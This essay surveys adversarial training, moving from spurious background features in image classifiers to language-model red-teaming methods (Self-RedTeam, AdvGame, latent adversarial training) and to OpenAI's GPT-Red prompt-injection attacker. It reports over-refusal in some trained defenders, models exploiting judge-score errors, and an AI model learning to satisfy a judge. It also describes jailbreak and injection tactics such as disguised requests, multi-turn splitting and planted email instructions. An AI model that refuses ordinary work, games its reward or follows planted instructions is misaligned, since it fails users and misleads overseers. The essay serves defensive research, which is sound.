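Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset by combining photographs of birds with new backgrounds. A classifier has to label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the pictures show a waterbird on water or a landbird on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 pictures show a waterbird on land.

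The bird is a core feature, which determines the right answer. The background is a spurious feature, which usually goes with the right answer but doesn't determine it. With ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues' classifier had an average accuracy of 97.0%, but only 63.7% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

Naming the background is much like pursuing a proxy goal, and a photograph of a waterbird on land is like a distinguishing level. Shah and colleagues describe several classifiers in these terms, including one that looked for rulers instead of tumours in photographs of skin and another that detected snow instead of wolves.

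The comparison with the CoinRun agent is weaker on skill. The agent showed its skill by dodging enemies on its way past the coin, whereas a classifier only gives an answer. If it calls a duck on grass a landbird, it may be ignoring the duck's features or may never have learned to recognise them. Langosco and colleagues note that failures of capability and of goal are hard to separate in this kind of learning. Retraining can help to tell them apart. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) describes earlier work suggesting that classifiers often learn the core features even when they favour spurious ones, and that a little retraining on data without the spurious feature can shift them towards the core features.

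### Why small changes can favour the background

Earlier tests on a handful of classifiers had hinted that adversarial training can make a classifier rely more on spurious features, and Moayeri and colleagues set out to explain why. They studied a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. For such a model, the worst error an adversary with budget ε can cause is

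ordinary error + ε × (size of the weights)

How we measure the size of the weights depends on the kind of budget. We use the largest absolute weight for a sum budget, the square root of the sum of the squared weights for a distance budget, and the sum of the absolute weights for a per-pixel budget.

In a made-up example, the bird feature is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the background feature is +1 for water and −1 for land. One classifier's score is the bird feature alone, and a second's is bird + ½ × background. Each answers "waterbird" if its score is positive and "landbird" if it is negative. Without an attack, both are always right, because the second classifier still gives a waterbird on land a score of ½ and a landbird on water a score of −½.

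The second classifier gives a waterbird over water a score of 1.5. Under a distance budget, the size of its weights is √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12, so the adversary needs a budget of 1.5 / 1.12 ≈ 1.34 to reduce the score to zero. The table gives the budget needed in each case.

| Kind of budget | Bird alone | Bird and background, matching | Bird and background, not matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
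| Distance | 1 | 1.34 | 0.45 |
| Per-pixel | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Per-pixel, background values of ±3 and a weight of ¼ | 1 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

Suppose backgrounds match in 95% of pictures and the adversary has a distance budget of 1.2. It can then fool the bird-only classifier on every picture, but can fool the mixed classifier only on the 5% that don't match, so training against it favours the mixed classifier. With a budget of 0.8, training favours the bird-only classifier, because it now resists every attack while the mixed classifier still fails on the 5%.

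The background helps under a sum or distance budget because the adversary has to divide its budget between two features. Under a per-pixel budget, the adversary can change both features by the full amount, so the background helps only if its values are larger than the bird's. Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in a linear model with two core features and three spurious ones. Sum and distance budgets increased reliance on the spurious features, while per-pixel budgets did so only when the spurious features had a larger scale than the core ones.

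### Tests on trained classifiers

Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 classifiers adversarially trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Ten had trained with distance budgets and ten with per-pixel budgets. The researchers compared them with ordinary classifiers of the same two designs.

One test replaced each picture's background with one from another picture, either of the same class or of a random class. The difference in accuracy between the two versions measures reliance on the background. By this measure, nine of the ten distance-budget classifiers and five of the ten per-pixel ones relied on the background more than the ordinary classifiers did. For one design, random backgrounds cut accuracy by 18.9% after training with the largest distance budget, compared with 9.7% after ordinary training.

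On Waterbirds, all ten classifiers adversarially trained with a distance budget, and six of the ten trained with a per-pixel budget, lost more accuracy than the ordinary classifiers when the background didn't match the bird. Moayeri and colleagues retrained only each network's final layer on Waterbirds, so the test shows how adversarial training on ImageNet affected the earlier layers. It doesn't show what adversarial training on the bird pictures would do.

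Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures, which complicates the comparison. For the design with the 18.9% drop, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75.8% to 56.1% at the largest distance budget. Moayeri and colleagues therefore checked whether accuracy on other datasets fell in proportion. It did on blurred or noisy pictures, in which the background still matches the object. It fell by more on photographs of household objects in unusual settings, but these also showed the objects from odd angles, so the background may not explain the whole loss.

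The evidence is fairly strong for distance budgets and mixed for per-pixel budgets. In a wider network, some classifiers trained with per-pixel budgets even appeared to rely on the background less than the ordinary classifier did. Moayeri and colleagues' theory doesn't explain this result.

Another of their experiments shows that a spurious feature can protect a classifier against attack. They tinted small photographs red or green, so that the tint usually indicated which half of the classes a photograph belonged to. The more reliable the tint was, the more accurate ordinary classifiers were under attack, provided the test photographs had the same tints. A classifier can therefore do better against attacks without getting better at recognising the object.

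### When small changes reduce reliance

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) later identified conditions under which per-pixel changes help. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* models a core feature (the bird) and a spurious feature (the background) as noisy measurements. For a waterbird, the bird feature averages μ₁. The background feature averages μ₂ if the background matches the bird and −μ₂ if it doesn't, and it matches in a share ζ of the training pictures. For a landbird, the signs are reversed. A feature's separability measures how easily it divides the pictures into two groups. If each feature is a single number whose noise has a variance of 1, its separability is μ².

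Adversarial training recalculates the attack at every step, which makes it hard to analyse, so Wang, Pan and Wang simplified it to two stages. They first found the best linear classifier for the original data and used it to calculate the harmful changes. They then found the best linear classifier for the changed data. They compared the two classifiers on unchanged data in which half the backgrounds matched.

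The next table applies this model to three made-up cases, with a per-pixel budget of 0.1. Background weights are relative to a weight of 1 on the bird.

| μ₁ (bird) | μ₂ | Share matching | Weight on background, before and after | Accuracy on balanced data, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 75% | 0.28 → 0.25 | 82.3% → 82.7% |
| 1 | 2 | 95% | 0.89 → 1.26 | 63.1% → 57.9% |
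| 2 | 1 | 95% | 0.35 → 0.33 | 96.4% → 96.5% |

The adversary lowers both features by 0.1 for every waterbird, which removes a larger share of the feature with the lower average. In the first case, the background averages 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.5 over all waterbirds and the bird averages 1, so the background loses a fifth of its value and the bird loses a tenth. In the second case, the background averages 1.8, so it loses a smaller share than the bird does, and the new classifier relies on the background more.

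These cases follow the conditions that Wang, Pan and Wang found. Per-pixel budgets can reduce reliance on the spurious feature if the correlation is moderate, or if it is strong but the core feature is easier to separate. If the correlation is strong and the spurious feature is easier to separate, both per-pixel and distance budgets can make things worse. Distance budgets gave no consistent benefit in the other conditions. In the three cases above, the gains are tiny compared with the loss.

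Experiments on artificial data matched the theory, including some that recalculated the attack at every training step. But they used only linear classifiers and two features, and Wang, Pan and Wang acknowledge that separability is hard to measure in real images. Their analysis could explain Moayeri and colleagues' mixed results with per-pixel budgets, but nobody can yet use it to predict whether adversarial training will make a particular photograph classifier rely more or less on misleading features.

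Per-pixel training also leaves classifiers well short of human judgement. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated pictures that made pairs of adversarially trained classifiers disagree, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each of the four classifiers agreed with people about half the time on pictures made to split it from another. The rates had to average about half, because when two classifiers give opposite answers, exactly one can agree with the person. In a fairer comparison, 17 other robust classifiers that had not been used to make the pictures agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues did not trace the differences to backgrounds or any other particular feature.

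A classifier is sometimes right to use the background. When Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the backgrounds from ImageNet pictures in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, accuracy fell considerably for some classes but barely changed, or even rose, for others. An adversary that made a classifier ignore every background could therefore reduce its accuracy where the background is a useful clue.

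### What the adversary can change

The adversary alters each picture only slightly, so a waterbird over water is still a waterbird over water, and the backgrounds still match in 95% of the pictures however long training continues. The adversary can make each feature more or less useful, but unlike an adversary that chooses whole levels, it does not break the correlation between them. Making the adversary stronger did not help in Moayeri and colleagues' tests, where larger perturbation budgets generally increased reliance on the background.

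Training on small changes can still correct a classifier's reliance on some misleading features, such as the faint noise in Barnes's example, because the adversary can alter the noise without exceeding its limit on changes. A background usually takes up too much of the picture for the adversary to replace it within that limit.

Sagawa and colleagues used an adversary that could change how much each of the four combinations of bird and background counted in training, but couldn't alter the pictures. It kept giving more weight to the combinations with high error. Accuracy on the worst combination rose from 63.7% to 91.4%, while average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%.

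Much of that gain was possible without an adversary. Showing the classifier all four combinations equally often raised its accuracy on the worst one to 88.0%. The adversary mattered more in a language task, where a classifier had to judge whether one sentence contradicted another and words like "never" were a misleading clue. Accuracy on the worst group was 66.4% with ordinary training, 64.8% with equal weighting and 77.7% with the adversary.

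The method also needed strong limits on how closely the network could fit its training data. Otherwise the network could get every training picture right, including the 56 waterbirds on land, and still do badly on new ones. Someone also had to label the background of each training picture, which required knowing in advance which feature might mislead the classifier.

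## Small language models trained against a learned attacker

The adversary in image classification could alter a picture only slightly, so the right label stayed the same. An attacker that writes to a language model can change everything about a request, including whether it is harmful, so training against such an attacker also requires a judge to decide whether the model did the right thing in each exchange.

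### Two projects from 2022

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues automated the search for failures by having one copy of DeepMind's language model Gopher write test questions for another. They also trained attackers with reinforcement learning, using a classifier's scores of the replies as the reward and a penalty to keep the attacker's writing close to the original model's. According to the survey *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (2023), the method could also detect when Gopher was repeating its training data and look for bias across 31 groups of people. The researchers found failures but didn't train the target model to avoid them.

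*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, from the safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a system in which a language model wrote the next sentence of a story and a classifier blocked the sentence if it introduced an injury. Contractors first wrote passages describing injuries that the classifier let through. GPT-3 then paraphrased those passages, and contractors wrote more with a tool that suggested replacement words. After training on all of these, the classifier took contractors about twice as long to fool, 26 minutes instead of 13 with the tool and 44 instead of 20 without it.

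The training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. A test set of about 100,000 completions contained 2,447 injurious ones, and the original and final classifiers each missed two. They missed so few because the team had set both to block anything slightly suspicious, which also rejected about a quarter of the harmless completions. Passages that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on earlier classifiers, so most of the flaws they exposed had probably been there from the start, as with KataGo. The project fell short of its original aim, which *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022) describes as a system that never produced an injurious completion as far as the team could tell.

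Redwood relied on people partly because it had no automatic way to tell whether a passage described an injury, and its attempt to train a language model as the attacker failed. Researchers now also use language models as judges, so they can train an attacker and a defender together.

### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam, the method behind the equilibrium theorem for language models, uses one network as both attacker and defender, with different instructions for each role. Each round starts with a seed prompt from WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. The attacker reasons in private and then rewrites the seed, aiming to disguise a harmful request without changing what is being requested, or to make a harmless request look harmful while keeping it harmless.

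The defender sees only the rewritten prompt, and it also reasons in private before replying. WildGuard, a language model trained to judge safety, decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. These verdicts determine the two roles' opposing rewards for harm and refusal. The attacker also gets a bonus if WildGuard's label for its prompt, harmful or harmless, matches the seed's. The harmless seeds are meant to stop the defender from refusing everything.

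Liu and colleagues trained five models this way: Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and a version of that Llama model altered to refuse rarely. Self-play alone made the models worse at ordinary conversation. The largest Qwen model's win rate against GPT-4o on an instruction-following test fell from 37% to 21%. The researchers therefore mixed in 30,000 examples of each model's own answers to harmless prompts, which raised the win rate to 38%.

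The next table gives percentages before and after this combined training. The first two columns of results show how often attacks produced a harmful reply, and the last shows how often the model answered harmless prompts written to look like attacks.

| Model | Disguised harmful requests | Multi-turn attacks | Harmless prompts answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6 → 53.9 | 88 → 62 | 99.2 → 96.6 |
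| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4 → 48.9 | 88 → 80 | 99.2 → 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2 → 37.2 | 76 → 66 | 99.2 → 96.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 → 21.4 | Not reported | 98.4 → 93.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rarely refuses | 99.1 → 24.0 | Not reported | 99.2 → 80.6 |

Liu and colleagues report that attack success fell by up to 95% across 14 benchmarks. That figure matches Llama's result on undisguised harmful requests, where harmful replies fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. Disguised requests still succeeded between a fifth and just over half of the time.

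The multi-turn attacks remained the most successful. GPT-4o planned how to split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions, and another model sent them to the defender over three turns. The attack success rate against the 7B model fell from 88% to 80%, but the test covered only 50 harmful behaviours, so the difference is four behaviours and could easily be chance. Self-RedTeam trains on single exchanges, so its defenders were not trained to recognise a harmful request spread over several turns. They improved more against PAIR, in which an attacking model keeps revising a single prompt in response to the replies. PAIR's success rate against the 14B model fell from 21.8% to 10.8%.

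### Training only one side

To test whether the attacker helped, Liu and colleagues also trained defenders on a fixed set of prompts. With the conversation examples included, disguised requests from WildJailbreak succeeded against the 14B model 50.5% of the time after this training, compared with 37.2% after self-play. The other four models also resisted these requests better after self-play.

But WildJailbreak had also supplied the seeds. On "Do Anything Now" prompts, which tell the model to play a character without rules, self-play was no better than fixed prompts for any of the three Qwen models or the ordinary Llama model. For the 14B model, the rates were 10.6% with self-play and 10.4% with fixed prompts. Training against the attacker therefore helped most clearly on the attacks closest to those in training. Self-play also gave the defender 50% more training examples, which may account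 for some of the difference.

Training only the attacker, against a fixed defender, led to adversary collapse. The attacker kept returning to a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, regardless of the seed's topic. It also followed its instructions less and less, until only about 60% of its prompts matched the seed in being harmful or harmless.

Liu and colleagues measured the collapse in several ways. They checked how many word sequences the attacks shared, and used a language model to compare their meanings. By the second measure, self-play produced attacks that were 17.8% more diverse. They also had GPT-4o assign about 250 attacks from each attacker to one of 35 known tactics. If a share p of the attacks uses a given tactic, the entropy of the mix is

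H = −Σ p × log₂ p

and the effective number of tactics is 2 to the power H. Four equally common tactics would give H = 2 and an effective number of 4. The attacker with a fixed defender used one tactic, setting the request inside a detailed story, in 86.3% of its attacks, for an effective number of 1.9. The self-play attacker's most common tactic accounted for 29.8%, and its effective number was 4.6.

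A changing defender reduced the collapse but didn't eliminate it. Five of the 35 tactics made up about 99% of the self-play attacks. By the measure based on meaning, these attacks were only about 4% more diverse than those the model wrote before any training. Self-play may mostly have preserved variety that training against a fixed defender destroys.

### A separate attacker

Using one network as both attacker and defender causes its own problems. The ordinary Llama model refused to write an attack in about 25% of sampled cases, while the Qwen models almost never did. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that a model that can be prompted to write harmful attacks is also unsafe as a defender. Their method, AdvGame, trains two separate networks.

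AdvGame also changes the attacker's goal. The attacker wins on a harmful seed only if the defender complies, and on a harmless seed only if the defender avoids answering, so it has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. If the attacker instead earned the reverse of the defender's reward, it could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is a bad reply to any prompt. Training against such attacks would teach the defender little about harm.

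Paulus and colleagues compared AdvGame with Self-RedTeam on Qwen2.5 7B. The table gives attack success rates in percent. HarmBench is a set of ready-made attacks that other researchers developed against other models.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | "Do Anything Now" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond the original | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 |
| AdvGame with a fixed attacker | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
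| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |

The third row comes closest to isolating the effect of a learned attacker, because its attacker learned to write prompts in the required format but never learned to make them succeed. Most of the improvement appeared even with this attacker. Replacing it with one that learned to succeed roughly halved the remaining failures on WildJailbreak, reduced those on "Do Anything Now" prompts by about a third and made almost no difference on HarmBench.

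Other design choices mattered more. AdvGame's judge normally compares two replies and picks the better one. When it scored each reply separately, attack success on WildJailbreak was 30.8%, although rewards during training looked better. Paulus and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to exploit errors in the scores. Attack success reached 49.5% when the training text was written by the newest version of each model instead of a running average of recent versions, which changes more smoothly.

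AdvGame also failed to stop some attacks. On Llama 3.1 8B, "Do Anything Now" prompts succeeded 42.0% of the time after AdvGame training, compared with 49.3% before training and 32.3% after Self-RedTeam. GCG, an attack that uses the model's weights to build unreadable strings of text, succeeded about 25% of the time against both AdvGame defenders. Paulus and colleagues had deliberately trained only against readable prompts, and attacks that rewrite readable prompts succeeded just 7% to 13% of the time.

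The Llama defender also became too cautious, answering only 69.9% of harmless prompts written like attacks, down from 98.8%. Paulus and colleagues attribute this to its attacker, which was less capable than Qwen's and probably produced too narrow a range of harmless prompts that looked dangerous. If they are right, the familiar problem of an adversary that covers too little led here to needless refusals.

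The two teams tested their finished defenders against attacks that adapt to them, such as PAIR and GCG. But neither team used rewards to train a new attacker against its finished defender, although Tseng and colleagues had done this with Go programs. AdvGame's attacker succeeded against its Qwen defender on 11.3% of test requests, given ten tries at each, but the defender had trained against that attacker throughout.

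### A helper instead of an attacker

A second model can also improve safety by cooperating. *The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes WaltzRL, a method that trains a conversation model together with a feedback model that reads its draft replies. If the feedback model finds a draft unsafe or needlessly unhelpful, it suggests changes and the conversation model revises the draft. The feedback model earns reward according to how much the revision improves on the draft. Both models remain in use after training. The prompts come from fixed collections, so neither model learns to attack.

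On Llama 3.1 8B, WaltzRL reduced harmful replies to WildJailbreak's disguised requests from 39.0% to 4.6%, and refusals of harmless prompts in another test from 45.3% to 9.9%. Training the conversation model alone on the same reward reduced them to 13.2% and 11.9%. So most of the improvement didn't require an attacker or a helper, although WaltzRL had also trained on attacks from WildJailbreak.

WaltzRL's 4.6% does not show that it beats AdvGame or Self-RedTeam. The three papers used different judges, and their failure rates for the same Llama model on WildJailbreak's disguised requests, before any of this training, were 67.5%, 58.6% and 39.0%. WaltzRL's result was also measured on two models working together. The conversation model may still draft a harmful reply that the feedback model then catches, so the final rate is weaker evidence of what either model would do alone.

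### Disturbing a model's internal activations

In latent adversarial training, the adversary directly changes a language model's activations, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer as the model processes text, so it doesn't have to search for prompts. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) recommends disturbing four evenly spaced layers and limiting the size of the disturbance at each. The adversary calculates these disturbances much as it does for pictures.

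*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives the objective as

min over models of max over disturbances δ of [ error on the harmless reply − error on the harmful reply ]

The error on a reply is high when the model assigns that reply a low probability. The adversary therefore makes the harmful reply more likely, and training counters this by making the harmless one more likely. The adversary takes 16 small steps to find each disturbance, and the model then takes four training steps against it.

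In principle, this could cover attacks that nobody has thought to write, if they affect the activations in similar ways. But the objective has no term for answering harmless requests, so a model can satisfy it by refusing everything. When Liu and colleagues applied latent adversarial training to Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks fell from 67.5% to 13.8%, but the share of harmless questions the model answered in another test fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. The method hasn't always harmed helpfulness this much. Paulus and colleagues tested a publicly released version built on the older Llama 3, and it answered 62.0% of the harmless questions in the same test.

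### Avoiding harm or recognising attacks

A falling attack success rate has at least two possible explanations. The model may have a more stable aim of avoiding harm, or it may have become better at recognising prompts that look like attacks. The training relies heavily on recognition, because the defender isn't told which kind of seed a prompt came from and has to work it out from the text.

The results before training also suggest that Qwen2.5 14B's main weakness was in recognising harmful requests. It gave harmful replies to 2.2% of plain harmful requests but 74.2% of disguised ones. Since it already avoided obvious harm, much of what it gained from self-play was probably skill at recognising disguised requests. The altered Llama model, by contrast, gave harmful replies to 55.3% of plain harmful requests before training and 1.9% after. Training therefore changed its behaviour even when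 the harm was easy to recognise, though it may still have learned only a rule about certain kinds of request.

Harmless prompts written like attacks are a better test, because a model trying to avoid harm would answer them, while one trying to refuse anything that looks like an attack would not. One of Liu and colleagues' experiments appears to have produced the goal of refusing anything that looks like an attack. When they trained the ordinary Llama model by self-play without private reasoning, disguised harmful requests succeeded only 2.4% of the time, the lowest rate of any version they trained. But the model answered just 52.8% of harmless prompts written like attacks. It still answered 98.5% of harmless questions that merely contained alarming words, so it seems to have been reacting more to the structure of an attack than to its content.

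With private reasoning and the conversation examples, the same model answered 93.6% of the harmless prompts written like attacks, so it was not following such a crude rule. This result is weaker evidence that the model has a stable aim, because the attacker wrote prompts of this kind throughout training.

Multi-turn attacks test the opposite case, a harmful request that doesn't look like an attack. Their high success rates could mean that the defender mainly recognises suspicious prompts, or that it aims to avoid harm but fails to recognise where the questions lead. To tell these apart, researchers could ask the model about the whole conversation and check whether it recognises the harmful purpose, and whether it still helps after recognising it.

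Self-RedTeam's shared network is a more direct reason to doubt that the training instils a general aim of avoiding harm. The same weights are rewarded for refusing harmful requests in one role and for writing them in the other. So training rewards harmlessness only under the defender's instructions. Liu and colleagues recommend extra safeguards against people using the attacker role. AdvGame removes this conflict by keeping the attacker separate from the defender.

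Under both methods, the model could also learn the proxy goal of satisfying the judge. Liu and colleagues addressed part of this concern by training the 7B Qwen model with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and using WildGuard for the tests that needed a judge. Eight of 11 safety measures were better than after training with WildGuard. The gains therefore don't depend on one judge's quirks, but both judges may make the same mistakes.

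## Prompt-injection training of OpenAI's production models

A language model that works as an agent reads a lot of text that its user didn't write, such as web pages, emails and files. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in that text for the model to follow. For example, a user might ask for a summary of an email that contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox.

This looks like a test of objectives. In ordinary use, nearly all the instructions a model reads come from people it is supposed to obey, so "do what the user wants" and "follow any instructions in the text" lead to the same behaviour. Planted text separates the two, much as moving the coin did in CoinRun. A model that falls for it often still carries out the attacker's task competently. An attack's success is also fairly easy to judge, because a program can often check whether the model gave away a secret number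 or sent data to the wrong place.

OpenAI has trained its models against a learned attacker to resist prompt injection, on a far larger scale than the projects with small models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker and its use in training GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026. The models are meant to follow an instruction hierarchy in which system messages rank first, followed by developers' instructions, users' instructions and text returned by tools. A direct injection is a user's message that tries to override the levels above it, while an indirect injection arrives in third-party content.

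### How the attacker trained

GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Wallace and colleagues took tasks that OpenAI already used to train its models, such as searching the web, handling email and writing code. They let the attacker change one part of each task, usually the text returned by a single tool or a few unimportant files.

The attacker receives a goal, such as getting the defender to leak simulated private data or delete a directory. It can test drafts on the defender and revise them before submitting one. Ordinary software and other language models check that the attack stays within the rules, and an invalid attack earns no reward. If the attack is valid, the defender continues its task with the planted text in place. The attacker earns reward if the defender carries out the attacker's goal, and the defender earns reward for resisting and finishing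 the user's task.

Without the validity check, the attacker could win by altering parts of the task that no real outsider controls. The reward for finishing the task matters just as much, because it keeps the defender from refusing everything.

The run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of a recent production model in the GPT-5 series. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run. They tested the result on scenarios from a public contest in which people tried to attack AI agents (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of these scenarios, compared with 13% for the human contestants, according to OpenAI's shorter account, *GPT‑Red* (2026). Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

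A smaller experiment tested whether the attacker's learning helps the defender. The defender, a small GPT-5 model, trained against direct injections from a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker that could try out drafts, or an attacker that learned alongside it. On held-out tests, the defender's robustness rose fastest and ended highest with the learning attacker.

### One defender or several

In preliminary experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. This is another case of adversary collapse, and as with Self-RedTeam, it happened even though the defender was also learning.

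Wallace and colleagues therefore trained the attacker against many defenders, including models highly resistant to different types of attack. An attack that works on one defender may fail against the next, so the attacker has to look for each defender's particular weaknesses. Vinitsky and colleagues had done the reverse with simulated robots, training one agent against several adversaries.

To see whether this worked, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed defenders, then tested whether the attacks that beat one defender also beat the other eight. Many did not transfer well, so the attacker had found different weaknesses in different models. The evidence that its attacks also became more varied overall comes mostly from reading examples, whereas Liu and colleagues counted tactics.

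Training only the attacker had a similar drawback to training against one defender. The attacker became better at beating the model it faced but worse against others, and more prone to collapse. When both sides learned, later versions of the attacker did better against nearly all versions of the defender, old and new. That is a good sign, because players that only adapted to each other's latest version, like the robot and the wind, would lose their ability to beat old opponents.

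### Results for GPT-5.6

GPT-5.6 did not take part in this contest. OpenAI instead trained it partly on injections that GPT-Red wrote after finishing its own training. GPT-5.6 therefore learned from a strong attacker, but the attacker was not adapting to it.

Wallace and colleagues kept some material out of that training for testing. They ranked GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back one dataset from each area, such as web search, and all of agentic coding, in which a model works with files and software tools. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks on these held-out sets, and some of the remaining failures may be errors in labelling or grading. Its resistance carried over to harder attacks and unfamiliar tasks, though much of it was lost, and the attacks still appear to have come mainly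 from GPT-Red.

In another test, GPT-Red attacked each model from GPT-5.3 onwards in the contest scenarios, trying out drafts as it had in training. Its success rate fell with each generation, to below 4% against GPT-5.6. The test was harder for GPT-5.6 than a replay of old attacks, because GPT-Red could adapt its drafts to the model. But GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, so the test was easier than facing an adversary trained against the finished system, as Tseng and colleagues' Go programs did.

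After a person corrected one grading error, the results showed that GPT-5.6 had also resisted every human-written attack from the contest. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the contestants had succeeded in only 13% of scenarios against GPT-5.1 and could not adapt their attacks to GPT-5.6.

Resistance to one class of direct injection rose from 5.2% in GPT-5.1 to 95.9% in GPT-5.6. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered this class, so later models had probably trained on examples of it. GPT-5.1 had learned to follow the instruction hierarchy without attacks from a strong learned attacker, but the two models are several releases apart and also differ in many other ways.

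OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers more of the generations in between and gives the percentage of known attacks that each model resisted. "Connectors" are links to outside services such as email.

| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Connectors | 64.9 | 97.1 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Search and function-calling | 42.3 | 56.8 | 69.7 | Not reported | 91.0 |

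It is hard to tell how much of this rise came from training against learned attackers. Wallace and colleagues date the first use of GPT-Red's precursors to GPT-5.2, while OpenAI's shorter account dates it to GPT-5.3. If the later date is right, the largest gain in the table, from 64.9% to 97.1%, came before any model had trained on the precursors' attacks.

### Outside tests and later models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The attacker moves second* that attackers can get past many published defences by adapting to them. OpenAI's own tests can't establish how well GPT-5.6 would resist attackers unlike GPT-Red, so results from other organisations matter.

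Gray Swan, the security company behind the contest, has a prompt-injection benchmark. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, by the security expert Schneier (2026), quotes results on it from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model. By this measure, GPT-5.6, which trained on attacks from the finished GPT-Red, was hardly more robust than GPT-5.5, although GPT-5.5 had also trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red.

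The contrast is clearer in the two cheaper GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna. The middle column below gives GPT-Red's success rate per attempt with indirect injections, as reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

| Model | GPT-Red, per attempt | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
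| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The order is reversed, with Luna doing best against GPT-Red and worst against Gray Swan's attacks. The differences in the middle column are small and may be noise, but either way GPT-Red's success rate would have been a poor guide to how these models handle other people's attacks. Perhaps all three learned to resist GPT-Red's kind of attack about equally well, while their resistance to other kinds depended more on general ability.

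Sol was probably also much more vulnerable in some scenarios than in others, similar to the gaps that remained in KataGo's play. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, at least one of 15 attempts would have succeeded 1 − 0.969¹⁵ ≈ 38% of the time, but the measured rate was about half that.

The next generation improved on outside tests too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a model whose training continued the GPT-Red approach. Resistance to indirect injections rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra. On 1,810 attacks chosen from Gray Swan's contests of early 2026, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. This comparison used a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, which may account for part of the gain.

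Two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, followed later in September. Bao (鲍) covers OpenAI's October update about them in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* and reports that GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% on indirect injections and GPT-6 Luna 95.80%. If the test had not changed, GPT-6 Luna did slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Luna.

Anthropic's models have done better than OpenAI's on Gray Swan's benchmark. In the results that Schneier quotes, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The Opus 5 system card reports a fall from 31.5% to 3.70% between the same two models in one of Anthropic's own tests, with extended thinking and without safeguards. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of training against a learned attacker. Wallace and colleagues cite Anthropic among developers that reward models for resisting attacks, but the attacks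 they list come from people, prompted models and real misuse.

Less evidence is available for Google. When Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were current, VentureBeat compared safety documents and found no published injection results for the Gemini 3 series. An earlier Gray Swan benchmark did include Gemini 3 Pro. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attack success rates for models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 reached 92%.

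### Keeping to the user's goal or spotting planted text

A model that resists injections may hold its user's goal more firmly than it did before training, or it may have learned to spot planted instructions and ignore them. The two overlap, because a model whose objective is to serve its user still has to work out which text comes from the user. If the model was failing only at that, its objective was already sound and the training improved a skill, as in KataGo.

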